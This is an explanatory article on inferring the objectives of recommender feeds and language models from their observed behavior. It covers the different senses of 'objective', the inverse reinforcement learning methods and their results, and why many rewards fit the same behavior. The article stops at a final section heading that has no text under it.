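# Inferring what a deployed system optimizes from its observed behavior

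## What does it mean for a deployed system to have an objective?

Companies and public bodies now leave many small decisions to software. A recommender system picks which videos, posts or products a person sees, and in what order. A pricing algorithm sets the price of a flight or a night's stay. An AI agent, a program built on a language model, books, buys or writes on someone's behalf. The people who build such a system usually give it a quantity to maximize, such as clicks, minutes watched or profit per sale, and that quantity is its objective. Outsiders rarely get to see the objective, so researchers, journalists and regulators try to infer it from what the system does.

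Anyone trying to infer a deployed system's objective from its behavior first has to settle what they are looking for. Inside the companies that run these systems, "the objective" can mean at least four things, and a sentence like "the feed optimizes watch time" may be true of one and false of another.

### Four things called "the objective"

This is easiest to see in recommenders, because much of their design is public. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) describes the common design, based on company blogs, employees' papers, journalism and leaked documents. Automated moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. A fast, rough filter cuts what remains, potentially millions of items, to about 500 candidates. A ranking stage scores each candidate, and a last pass reorders the list so that, for instance, one author does not fill the screen.

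The ranking stage relies on machine-learning models, each with a training objective, which is usually predictive accuracy. The model estimates how likely a given user is to like, share or comment on a given post, and training adjusts it to reduce its errors. Correctly predicting that nobody will watch a video meets this objective as well as correctly predicting a hit. At this level, it is therefore a mistake to say that the system maximizes engagement (clicks, likes, comments, viewing time and similar measures).

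Engagement enters with the ranking weights, the numbers that combine the predictions into a score:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(share) + …

Here P(like) is the predicted probability of a like, and w₁ sets how much a like counts relative to a comment or a share. A weight can be negative if the action signals annoyance. According to *Choosing the Right Weights* (Thorburn and colleagues, 2023), employees typically choose these numbers from test results, user surveys and their own judgement, but some companies have an algorithm search for the weights that best raise a single overriding metric. Training and weighting are not always separate steps. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes systems in which engineers assign a value to each kind of past behavior and then train a neural network to predict the value of showing an item. The weights are then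 part of the training data and don't appear in an explicit formula like the one above.

Engineers also change these systems constantly. They try each change in an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get the new version and others keep the old, and use the launch metric to decide whether to keep it. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with experts from 15 platforms and four universities, puts the number of experiments at 10,000 to more than 100,000 a year for platforms with over 10 million monthly users. At that rate, the launch metric acts as a selection pressure. A feed that has been through thousands of tests will probably have drifted toward whatever raises the metric, even if the metric appears nowhere in the ranking formula. The pressure is limited, however, because test results are only one of several inputs to a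 launch decision, as the workshop participants agreed.

The launch metric can also change from one test to another. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) considers subscription services such as Netflix, where most changes affect retention too little for an ordinary test to detect. Retention is the "north star" that measures business success directly, but experimenters rely on a more sensitive proxy, such as engagement. The paper proposes judging a change by *a* × (effect on the proxy) + (1 − *a*) × (effect on the north star), where *a* shrinks toward zero as the test grows. Under that rule, two changes tested on very different numbers of users are judged by somewhat different objectives.

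The business goal behind all this is revenue, profit or subscribers over quarters and years. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, Arvind Narayanan (2023) explains that a feed cannot be optimized for this goal directly because nobody has a good way to measure how showing one post to one person affects revenue next year. Engagement provides immediate feedback on every post, so companies use it as a proxy, though sometimes a poor one. *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (2019) cites many reports in which click-through rates failed to capture business value, so a company can optimize a metric that does not serve its own goal.

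### An invented video feed

Take an imaginary video service, Tern, that lives on advertising. Its models estimate three things for each user and video: how many minutes the user will watch, how likely the user is to call the video "worth my time" in a survey, and how likely the user is to tap "not interested". In January the score is just the predicted minutes. In February the engineers test a new score:

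minutes + 6 × P(worth my time) − 20 × P(not interested)

| Video | Predicted minutes | P(worth my time) | P(not interested) | January score | February score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity compilation | 5.0 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| Bicycle repair lesson | 2.5 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 2.5 | 5.7 |

The compilation leads in January and the repair lesson in February. Over a two-week test, watch time falls by 1 percent, but the number of days on which people open the app rises by half a percent. Tern's launch metric is days of use, so the team keeps the change.

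Whether Tern optimizes watch time depends on which part of the system we mean. Its trained models never did, because they were trained to be accurate. Its ranking weights did in January, but have done so only in part since February. Its launch metric does not, since the team has just given up minutes to get more visits. Its business goal is advertising revenue, so minutes matter only insofar as they bring in money. A critic who says Tern optimizes watch time and a spokesman who denies it could therefore both be telling the truth. An auditor who studied the feed throughout January would have had excellent evidence that it optimized watch time, but would have guessed wrongly what the company would do next.

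Sigerson and colleagues report a real example from YouTube, which once ranked trashy, tabloid-like videos lower. After three weeks, watch time had fallen by 0.5 percent, but after three months it was higher than for users without the change. A team deciding by watch time would drop the change at three weeks but keep it at three months, so a launch metric is well defined only with a time window. Such reversals seem uncommon. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95 percent of the time.

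It also matters which system the claim is about. Meßmer and Degeling (2023), in *Auditing Recommender Systems*, point out that YouTube's homepage, search, autoplay and Shorts are separate products, each with its own development team and objectives, so "YouTube's objective" is ambiguous. The four senses also apply fairly easily to other kinds of system. A hotel site might train one model to forecast demand, use a separate rule to turn forecasts into prices, and judge changes to that rule by their effect on bookings. Sigerson and colleagues suggest that for chatbots, the changes tested would be tweaks to the language model or to its standing instructions.

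Outsiders can see some of the four more clearly than others. Moehring and colleagues reviewed what platforms disclose about their recommenders under the European Union's Digital Services Act. They found that platforms gave details about the input data, fewer about the predictions, and none about the metrics companies use to evaluate the systems and the teams that build them. This gap matters because the launch metric is probably the best single guide to how a system will change.

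### Implied objectives and intent

An outsider can recover only an implied objective from a system's behavior, meaning an objective that would explain what the system did. A system with the implied objective X behaves as if it were maximizing X, whether or not X is written down, appears in the code, or matches what anyone at the company intended.

Advertisements featuring earwax and toenail fungus show why the distinction between an implied objective and an intended one matters. Someone who saw only the output might infer the objective "maximize disgust", which would predict fairly well which ads come next but is almost certainly nobody's aim. Narayanan's essay attributes these ads to low click rates. So few people click on any ad that one clicked by 0.1 percent of viewers, perhaps out of morbid curiosity, counts as a success, and the calculation ignores everyone who leaves in disgust. Advertisers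 have learned to exploit this.

An implied objective is often enough for prediction. A seller deciding which photograph to put first, or a regulator estimating what a new teenage account will see, needs a rule that forecasts the system's behavior, whether or not anyone intended the system to follow it. But the forecast is reliable only in conditions like those already observed, because more than one objective usually fits the same record, and those objectives can imply different behavior in new conditions.

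Proving that a company meant to push angry content requires evidence of what people there knew and chose, such as memos, test results they read, or testimony. A system's behavior can suggest the wrong intent. Facebook's stated aim for its 2018 ranking change was to favor posts from friends and family, but by Narayanan's account the change gave more reach to content that provoked outrage. Inferring the purpose from that effect would have given the wrong answer, at least about the company's intent at launch. Finding out what the company later knew and did about it requires documents.

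Proving deception requires a statement as well as a behavior. Suppose Tern tells its users "we do not optimize for watch time". Even where a law requires only that a statement misled people, regardless of intent, the investigator has to show that the statement was false, and that depends on which of the four objectives it was about. An implied objective can show that the feed behaves as though it were optimizing for watch time, which is a good reason to demand the documents but not a substitute for them.

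### What an outsider has to work with

Much of the vocabulary for this kind of inference comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and feedback. A policy is the rule by which a system chooses an action in each situation. For Tern, the situation is the user, their viewing history and the time of day, and the action is the list of videos it shows. A reward function scores each combination of situation, action and outcome, for example by giving one point for every minute the user then watches.

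Every deployed system has a policy, since it does something in every situation it meets, but many have no reward function in their code. Tern's feed, for example, only sorts videos by a formula. A reward function that a researcher computes from such a feed's behavior is only an implied objective. Rewards may also be delayed. In a comparison of five social media feeds for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Laura Edelson, Frances Haugen and Damon McCoy describe how platforms insert unfamiliar content to learn a user's interests, sometimes in place of something the user would like more right now. Anyone who scored each video separately would count these insertions as errors.

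What a system shows also depends on its choice set, the options it could have picked, including those it did not show. If local news never turns up in Tern's feed, the ranking weights may count against it, the rough filter may never have put it among the 500 candidates, moderation may have removed it, or nobody may have uploaded any. The feed looks the same in each case. Choice sets also differ between platforms. Edelson and her co-authors report that half of the candidates for X's main feed come from sources the user does not follow, so the same weights would produce very different results on X and on a feed limited to friends.

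Most outside researchers have only black-box access: they can supply inputs and see outputs, but not code, weights or internal data. They can open accounts, watch videos and record what comes back, and Meßmer and Degeling note that this requires no cooperation from the platform. More access does not necessarily settle what a system optimizes. Twitter's own researchers had a control group whom the company had kept off the algorithmic timeline, and they found that the algorithm amplified mainstream right-wing posts more than left-wing ones, but their study could not explain why. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* welcomed the release of the company's engagement formula but said that the published code left the most interesting questions open.

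### Whose interests the objective weighs

*Beyond Personalization* (2019) observes that, in a trivial sense, a recommender is meant to represent the interests of the single organization that runs it. But other parties also have a stake in its recommendations. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (2025) distinguishes the consumers who receive recommendations, the providers whose items compete to be recommended, the system's owner, and outside parties, such as an agency that polices hiring discrimination and can impose requirements on a job site's operator. Advertisers also have a stake when advertising funds the system.

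Their interests conflict because there are few places near the top. Suppose two kettles suit a customer equally well, but one earns the shop €2 and the other €9. An objective that counts only the customer's satisfaction ranks them equally. If the objective also gives profit a little weight, the €9 kettle always ranks first. The customer may pay more without knowing there was a choice, and the maker of the other kettle loses sales without learning why. *Economic Recommender Systems* (2023) notes that a retailer that earns money on each transaction may want to shift customers toward its more profitable items.

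Edelson and her co-authors write that social media feeds are "optimized to be good for advertisers first and users second". They argue mainly from how the companies earn money, which is stronger evidence of the companies' motive than of how the feeds behave. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* examined the ranking itself and found that users did not prefer the political tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking selected for them. Yet a ranking can depart from users' preferences for reasons that have little to do with advertisers. TikTok has sometimes guaranteed a creator a minimum number of views to keep that person posting, and a platform may promote some items to be fair to the people who made them. An auditor who finds such a departure still has to determine whether the system gives weight to something besides users' preferences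 or measures those preferences badly.

Researchers infer a deployed system's objective from its behavior in three main ways. In audits, they run test accounts that imitate users, vary one trait or habit at a time, and compare what the system serves. Revealed-preference analysis, which economists devised to study consumers, infers what a chooser values from its choices among known options. Inverse reinforcement learning computes the reward functions under which an observed policy would be optimal or nearly optimal.

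## How does inverse reinforcement learning compute an objective from behavior?

The simplest case of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) takes only school algebra. Suppose an auditor knows that a feed scores each video as

score = w × P(like) + expected seconds watched

and can see both predictions for every video, but does not know w, the number of seconds of viewing that a like is worth. She records the order of two pairs of videos.

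| Ranked higher | Ranked lower | What the order implies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: P(like) 0.04, 40 s | A: P(like) 0.10, 20 s | 0.04w + 40 > 0.10w + 20 | w < 333 |
| C: P(like) 0.08, 20 s | D: P(like) 0.03, 30 s | 0.08w + 20 > 0.03w + 30 | w > 200 |

Each observed choice gives an inequality on w, and together the choices here place w between 200 and 333. More data will not necessarily narrow this interval. If one video beats another on both P(like) and seconds, any positive w ranks it first, so the auditor learns nothing about w. She needs pairs in which the two measures disagree and the value of w that would flip their order lies inside the interval. For example, if one video is ahead by 0.04 in P(like) and the other by 10 seconds, she can tell from their order whether w is above or below 250.

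Real data would eventually contradict the formula. If the feed also ranks video G (0.05, 10 s) above video H (0.02, 22 s), w must exceed 400, and no value of w fits all three observations. The feed may use a third prediction that the auditor left out, the engineers may have changed w between observations, or her figures may be wrong. An IRL algorithm therefore needs a rule for choosing among the many weights that fit, and preferably another for when none fit.

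### From single choices to sequences

A feed makes many choices for the same person, and each one changes the situation for the next. A video that is watched for ten seconds less than another may keep someone on the feed for an extra half hour, so a system that plans ahead will sometimes pick the item with the lower immediate score. IRL models such problems as a Markov decision process: a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability of reaching each next state after each action, and a reward for each state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later.

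Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal. Call the action that the system takes in each state action 1. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) presents the result, the policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 in every state.

R is the list of rewards, one per state, I is the identity matrix, and P₁ and Pₐ are tables of the probabilities of moving between states under the observed action (action 1) and another action a. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the long-run value of each state if the system keeps behaving as observed. The condition therefore requires the observed action to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action would lead to.

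Take a feed whose users are either absorbed or restless. After a familiar video, an absorbed user stays absorbed with probability 0.8, and a restless one becomes absorbed with probability 0.6. After an unfamiliar video, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.3. The feed always shows the familiar video. In both states this raises the chance of an absorbed user by 0.3, so the policy is optimal whenever the absorbed state has at least as much long-run value as the restless one. With γ = 0.9, the difference in long-run value is 1.22 times the difference in reward, and the whole condition shrinks to

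R(absorbed) ≥ R(restless).

Watching this feed forever would reveal nothing more. Rewards of 1 and 0 satisfy the condition, but so do 100 and 99, or 0 and 0. More generally, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even perfect information about optimal behavior does not determine the reward.

Ng and Russell called this degeneracy and proposed two ways to choose among the rewards that explain the behavior. One favors rewards that put the observed action as far as possible ahead of the next best. The other penalizes large rewards, which tends to leave only a few states with any reward. With both, a computer can find an answer quickly by linear programming. But the preference for sharp, simple explanations comes from the analyst, and a company's actual objective may be neither sharp nor simple.

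### Maximum-margin IRL

Listing a reward for every state is hopeless when a state includes a person's whole viewing history. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead described each state by a short list of features φ(s), such as minutes watched and likes given, and assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of them, w · φ(s). The value of a policy π then depends only on its feature expectations, the discounted totals of each feature that it produces on average:

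μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …], and value = w · μ(π).

Their algorithm searches for weights that make the observed policy look better than its rivals, and it generates the rivals as it goes:

1. Estimate the feature expectations μ_E of the observed system from recorded sequences, and start a list of rivals with an arbitrary policy.
2. Find the weights w, of length at most 1, that give the observed system the widest margin over its closest rival. In symbols, maximize the smallest value of w · (μ_E − μ_j) over all rivals j on the list.
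3. Stop if the margin is below a chosen tolerance.
4. Otherwise, use ordinary reinforcement learning to compute the best policy for those weights, and add it to the list.
5. Go back to step 2.

Two rounds with invented totals per session, ignoring discounting, show how the weights move.

| Policy | Minutes watched | Likes |
|---|---|---|
| Observed feed | 30 | 9 |
| Random feed (first rival) | 18 | 4 |
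| Best feed for the first weights (second rival) | 34 | 2 |

The observed feed beats the random one by 12 minutes and 5 likes, so weighting minutes and likes 12 to 5 gives the widest margin. A like is then worth five-twelfths of a minute, or 25 seconds. But a feed designed to maximize that score would get 34 minutes and 2 likes and outscore the observed feed, so the observed feed cannot have been maximizing it. The next weights must favor the observed feed over both other feeds. The best choice is 1 to 8, which makes a like worth eight minutes and reduces the margin from 13 to 6.4. The process repeats until no weights make the observed feed beat every policy on the list by more than the tolerance.

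Abbeel and Ng proved that the loop ends after a limited number of rounds and that some mixture of the policies it has found will perform almost as well as the observed one, whatever the true weights are. But they wrote that the algorithm "does not necessarily recover the underlying reward function correctly". This hardly mattered for their purpose, which was to have a machine learn a task such as driving from a demonstration. A car that drives as well as its teacher is a success even if its reward function is wrong. An auditor wants the reward function itself, so producing a second feed that behaves like the first would not help.

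### Maximum-entropy IRL

The margin method copes badly with behavior that no single set of weights makes optimal. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the assumption of perfect choice with a probability. If every action has a predictable result, a path ζ through the states has probability

P(ζ) = exp(θ · f_ζ) / Z(θ),

where f_ζ is the total of each feature along the path, θ is the list of reward weights, and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and the probability rises exponentially with the reward. Among all the distributions that reproduce the observed feature totals, this is the one with the highest entropy, meaning that it builds in no other preference between paths.

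The analyst fits θ through repeated small corrections. They start with some weights, compute the feature totals those weights predict, and compare these with the observed totals. If the real system produced more likes than predicted, the analyst raises the weight on likes. The process stops when the totals match.

For the pairs of videos at the start, the formula replaces hard limits with odds. With w = 250, B scores 50 and A scores 45. If each point of difference multiplies the odds by e^0.2, the feed puts B first 73 percent of the time. It puts G above H 29 percent of the time, so the observation that made the inequalities inconsistent is now evidence against w = 250 but doesn't rule it out. The formula assumes that errors come from random mistakes by the feed. A feed that sorts strictly by score makes no such mistakes, and the apparent noise would come mostly from what the auditor measured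 badly or left out.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. They modeled the road network as more than 300,000 road segments with 900,000 possible moves between them, and described routes by 22 features such as road type and number of left turns. When given the start and end of a trip it had not seen, the model predicted a route that overlapped with the real one for 79 percent of the distance, compared with 72 percent for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route. This is good evidence that the learned weights predict routes. It is harder to say whether they match the drivers' actual priorities, because the study had no independent record of what the drivers cared about.

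### What an outsider to a recommender lacks

The taxi study had nearly everything IRL requires, largely because road maps are public, but an outside observer of a feed has much less.

| IRL requires | Taxi drivers | A recommender seen from outside |
|---|---|---|
| States | Position on the road network | The test account's own history, but not the profile the platform keeps |
| Available actions | Every turn at every junction | Only the items shown, not the other candidates |
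| Features | Road type, speed, lanes, turns | Public counts of likes and views, but not the platform's predictions for this user |
| Transition dynamics | Each turn leads to a known road | Unknown: how real users react to each item |
| A model of how well the system optimizes | Better routes are more likely | Unknown mixture of sorting, experiments, exploration and moderation |

The lack of transition dynamics looks like the most serious problem, and it is a serious one for IRL in general. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) explains that most methods assume the analyst can run new policies in the environment and see what happens. Step 4 of the margin loop depends on this. Some methods work from a fixed record, but the record doesn't show what would have followed from actions the system never took. A test account doesn't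 fill this gap, because researchers decide how it reacts to a video, and the feed may have been tuned to real people's reactions.

For some feeds, though, an auditor does not need the dynamics. If a system sorts videos by a fixed formula and does not plan ahead, each ranking is a separate choice, and the inequalities from the opening example are enough to bound the ranking weights. The auditor can learn little from these inequalities about any longer-term goal that led the engineers to choose those weights.

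Even this modest version requires knowing the features and the choice set. The auditor in the example could see the platform's predictions. A real auditor might estimate P(like) for video A from its public ratio of likes to views and get 0.10, while the platform predicts 0.07 for this particular user. The correct upper limit on w is then 667, twice what she calculated. If video A never appears, she can't conclude that B outscored it, because A may never have reached the ranking stage. Restricting the analysis to pairs of videos that both appear avoids that mistake, but the final reordering can still reverse their order.

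### Tests on language models

Language models are an easier case. Sun and van der Schaar point out that the transition dynamics are known exactly, because the next state is the text so far plus the word, or piece of a word, that the model has just added. Many language models are also trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model, standing in for human judgement, scores the language model's outputs and training adjusts the language model to get higher scores. These models therefore have a reward function to recover, and researchers who do the training themselves can check whether IRL finds it.

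Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, did this with two small open models, versions of Pythia with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They first trained both to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. Then they applied maximum-margin IRL to pairs of texts in which non-toxic text represented the trained model and toxic text represented the model before training. The method fitted a reward that scored the non-toxic text higher, with a heavier penalty for mistakes that favored toxic text. When used to classify toxic comments, the resulting rewards were 84.15 percent accurate for the smaller model and 88.52 percent accurate for the larger.

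A preliminary toy test used 500 short sentences, each describing a subject with a toxic or non-toxic adjective. The recovered reward had a precision of 0.75, so three-quarters of the items it assigned to the target class belonged there, and a recall of 0.90, so it found nine-tenths of that class. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, was only 0.40. Some of that shortfall was unavoidable because the true reward gave all non-toxic adjectives the same score apart from random noise, so they had no real order to recover.

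The recovered rewards also worked as replacements for the true reward in training. When Joselowitz and colleagues trained the 70-million-parameter model with the recovered reward, the probability of a toxic continuation fell from 12.4 to 6.2 percent, compared with 6.7 percent under the true reward. For the larger model, both rewards lowered the probability only slightly, from 23.7 to about 22 percent.

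This is a real achievement, but the analysts were not discovering an unknown objective. They knew that the training had targeted toxicity, and they drew their examples from 750 toxic and 750 non-toxic comments that were already labeled. If the training had also rewarded flattery, this procedure would probably have missed it unless flattery coincided with clean language. They also had the model as it was before training, and took their features from its hidden states, the internal numbers with which it represents a text. The customer of a commercial chatbot usually has access to neither the earlier model nor its hidden states. Joselowitz and colleagues reply that the method needs only the trained model's outputs and a sufficiently rich description of them, and that an analyst of a closed model can choose prompts that bring out the property of interest, but an analyst who can name that property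 already knows much of what the method is supposed to find.

The headline accuracies measure agreement with toxicity labels, but an auditor would want agreement with the reward that shaped the model. The larger model's recovered reward did worse on that measure, matching the true reward model on 72.0 percent of test cases. That is only about eight points better than a failed version of the smaller model's recovered reward, which called every comment non-toxic regardless of the text and still matched on 64.2 percent. In another 14.6 percent of cases, the larger model's recovered reward agreed with the labels where the true reward model did not, which suggests that it learned toxicity partly from the sorted examples rather than from the trained model's behavior. The headline accuracies may also be somewhat too high, because the error rates in the paper's appendix imply about 75 and 85 percent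 on the balanced test set.

That failed version came from a run in which RLHF had barely changed the language model, so the texts from before and after training differed too little for IRL to infer a reward. Even the successful run produced more than one answer. Joselowitz and colleagues obtained 60 reward models over 60 rounds of fitting, and among those that classified about equally well, some mainly penalized toxic text while others mainly rewarded clean text.

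*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025), a later study by the same group, addresses this ambiguity by computing a probability distribution over reward weights instead of a single best set. It starts with a broad distribution and updates it in five rounds as more pairs of outputs come in, using a formula for pairwise choices much like the one that gave B a 73 percent chance of ranking above A. The width of the distribution shows how much the data leave open, and it also affects training. A language model trained on the first round's reward avoided toxicity by repeating itself and breaking off in mid-sentence, but rewards from later rounds produced fluent text. The distribution was also wider for texts unlike those in the training data, which would give an auditor some warning of where not to trust the result.

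The follow-up used models of up to 8 billion parameters, and on toxicity the larger ones gave better results. On helpfulness, a vaguer quality, the recovered reward scored the trained model's output higher than the baseline's only about 73 percent of the time, and a model eight times larger improved this by less than half a percentage point. The method still needs paired outputs from before and after training. A narrow distribution shows only that the data tightly constrain the weights on the features the analyst chose. If the true objective depends on something those features miss, the distribution can narrow around the wrong answer.

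### Uses on live commercial systems

IRL has seen little use outside the laboratory. *IR³* (2026), which applies IRL to language models to find and repair flaws in what they learned to maximize, notes that the technique "has seen limited use as a post-hoc auditing tool" for models trained with RLHF. No published audit appears to have used IRL to recover the objective of a live commercial feed. Researchers who audit recommenders tend to measure other properties. *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, 2024), for example, proposes measures of how far users can change their own recommendations and how much they affect other people's. An auditor can estimate these with black-box access and without any theory of what the system maximizes. Economists do estimate the weights behind product rankings, but they use models of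 single choices rather than long sequences.

The closest case comes from financial markets. In *Gaussian Process-Based Algorithmic Trading Strategy Identification*, Yang, Qiao and colleagues (2015) applied IRL to real orders for E-Mini futures, which track an American share index. They modeled each trader, often a computer program, as a decision-maker with an unknown reward function, inferred that function from the orders, and used it to group and recognize traders. An earlier paper, *Behavior Based Algorithmic Trading Strategy Identification*, distinguished high-frequency traders from others with more than 90 percent accuracy in a simulation of the same market.

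The market study was possible because market operators keep an audit trail of what each participant does, and because several members of the team had worked as staff or contractors for the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the American regulator of these markets. An outsider to a feed has neither advantage. The task was also easier than finding an objective, because Yang and colleagues judged the inferred rewards by how well those rewards sorted traders. Rewards can sort traders without matching what any firm had programmed its software to maximize.

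## Why can many objectives explain the same behavior?

Researchers call an objective identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would single it out. Data on behavior alone almost never does, so more of it would fill only some of the gaps in an outsider's knowledge of a deployed system. Some of the remaining candidates are the same objective in different units, so the choice between them matters little. Others matter more because they fit everything the system has done so far but would lead it to do the opposite if its users changed.

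### Changes of scale

A feed that sorts videos by predicted minutes would produce the same order if it multiplied every prediction by 60 or added 100 to it, and an auditor doesn't need to know which it does. Squaring the minutes also preserves the order, but this can matter when the feed has to choose between one video and several. One ten-minute video scores 100 on the squared measure, while two six-minute videos score only 72 in total, although together they bring more minutes. An auditor could learn from such a choice whether the feed maximizes minutes or their squares, but could not learn this from sorted lists of single videos.

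The extreme case is an objective that assigns zero reward to everything. All actions are then equally good, so any behavior is optimal. This shows that fitting the data is weak evidence that a system optimizes a particular objective.

Noise in a system's choices can help identify its objective. Under the probabilistic choice rule of maximum-entropy IRL, a system with zero reward would choose at random, so a steady preference for one kind of video rules out the zero reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) proved that noisy comparisons can reveal more than perfect ones. A perfect comparison shows only which of two options is better, but if mistakes become rarer as the gap between the options widens, their frequency also shows the size of the gap. The proof requires the noise to have exactly the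 assumed form, so it does not apply to a feed that sorts strictly by score.

### Bonuses that cancel out

Objectives can also differ in what they reward and still lead to the same behavior. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward whenever the system moves from state s to state s′. Over a whole sequence, the discounted additions are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

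Each positive term cancels against the negative term in the next bracket, and the last positive term shrinks to zero because γ is below 1. The remaining term depends only on the starting state, which the system cannot change, so every policy gains or loses the same amount. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced this trick, called potential shaping, in 1999.

In the example of the feed whose users are either absorbed or restless, with γ = 0.9, suppose Φ is 10 for absorbed users and 0 for restless ones. The additions are then +9 when a restless user becomes absorbed, −1 when an absorbed user stays absorbed, −10 when an absorbed user turns restless, and 0 when a restless user stays restless. A user who becomes absorbed, stays absorbed for one more step and then turns restless adds 9 − 0.9 × 1 − 0.81 × 10 = 0. The feed would be the same if its objective were minutes alone, even though anyone who found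 "minutes watched, plus 9 points for each user drawn in" in a company memo would take it for a plan to hook people.

If the system optimizes perfectly, this holds however its users react, so testing it with different users or videos won't reveal the bonus, but changing how far ahead it plans would. With γ = 0.5, the same three steps add 9 − 0.5 − 2.5 = 6 points, so the feed now gains from drawing people in, beyond what it earns from the minutes they watch. Until the planning horizon changes, an auditor can predict what the feed will do equally well from either objective, but she can't tell whether the company values absorption for its own sake.

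### Reward now or value later

Cao and colleagues worked out the full set of alternatives for a system that varies its choices. They assumed entropy regularization: on top of its reward, the system gets a bonus, with weight λ, for spreading its choices over several actions. It then picks better actions more often, but never exclusively. Let π(a|s) be the share of the time that it picks action a in state s. For any function V of the states, the reward

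R(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

makes the observed policy the best one, where E[V(s′)] is the average of V over the states that may come next.

In the main step of the proof, the formula makes the long-run worth of an action, R(s, a) + γE[V(s′)], equal to λ log π(a|s) + V(s). A system of this kind chooses actions in proportion to exp(worth/λ), which is π(a|s) times exp(V(s)/λ). Since exp(V(s)/λ) is the same for every action in a given state, it cancels, leaving the observed policy.

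Suppose the two-state feed shows a familiar video 80 percent of the time and an unfamiliar one 20 percent of the time, to absorbed and restless users alike. As before, a familiar video raises the chance that the user is absorbed next by 0.3. With λ = 1 and V(restless) = 0, three choices of V(absorbed) give these rewards:

| V(absorbed) | Absorbed user, familiar video | Absorbed user, unfamiliar video | Restless user, familiar video | Restless user, unfamiliar video |
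|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −1.61 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| 5.13 | 1.21 | 1.21 | −3.00 | −3.00 |
| 10 | 2.58 | 3.89 | −5.62 | −4.31 |

The company would run exactly the same feed whether V(absorbed) were 0, 5.13 or 10, but for different reasons. At 0, it favors familiar videos for their own sake, perhaps because they are cheap to license. At 5.13, it cares only whether people are absorbed. At 10, it would rather show unfamiliar videos, perhaps to promote new creators, and shows familiar ones four times out of five only because they keep people absorbed.

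Many objectives can explain the same behavior because there are four rewards to find, but the auditor observes only two independent shares, one for each kind of user. That leaves two free numbers, the values of V in the two states. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that a policy of this kind depends only on differences between actions within the same state. But critics of a feed often want a comparison between states, such as whether the company prefers its users absorbed.

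*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) confirms the result and extends it to much more general sets of states and actions. It finds that the remaining ambiguity consists of potential shaping plus any change to the reward in situations that never arise. So if every test account in an audit belongs to an adult, the record does not constrain the reward for what the system shows to children.

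Analysts can always get a unique answer by assuming more. Economists usually assume that the reward for one "anchor" action in each state is known in advance, as Rawat and Rust (2026) describe in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If an auditor sets the reward for unfamiliar videos to zero in both states, she gets the first row of the table, shifted by a constant. If she assumes instead that the reward depends only on the user's state, as Ng and Russell did, she gets the second row. Both rewards fit the behavior perfectly, so the fit can't be used to detect a wrong assumption. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) narrows the set of possible rewards with other assumptions, for example that a reward that is free to vary over time rarely changes. That is doubtful for a feed that engineers keep adjusting.

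### Measures that move together

A feed that merely sorts, without planning, avoids the trade-off between present and future but has an ambiguity of its own. Suppose every video earns one like per 20 minutes watched. Then

w₁ × minutes + w₂ × likes = (w₁ + 0.05w₂) × minutes.

Suppose a system scores videos by a weighted sum of two measures, where the second is likes and the first is always 20 times the second. Weights of 1 and 0 then produce the same scores as weights of 0 and 20, or of 2 and −20, even though the last pair penalizes likes. Even a million rankings could not distinguish these weights. In practice the two measures are never perfectly proportional, but the closer they come, the fewer pairs of videos help distinguish the weights, and the more easily measurement error hides the differences.

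To tell whether a system optimizes watch time or likes, an auditor can look for items where the two are not proportional. A ten-hour recording of rain collects many minutes and few likes, and a short appeal for a lost dog does the reverse. Groups of users may differ too, since people watching on a television probably press the like button less than people holding a phone. Without such cases, the auditor can still predict the ranking as long as watch time and likes stay proportional, but her forecast may fail once creators start asking for likes.

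### How good is the system at its job?

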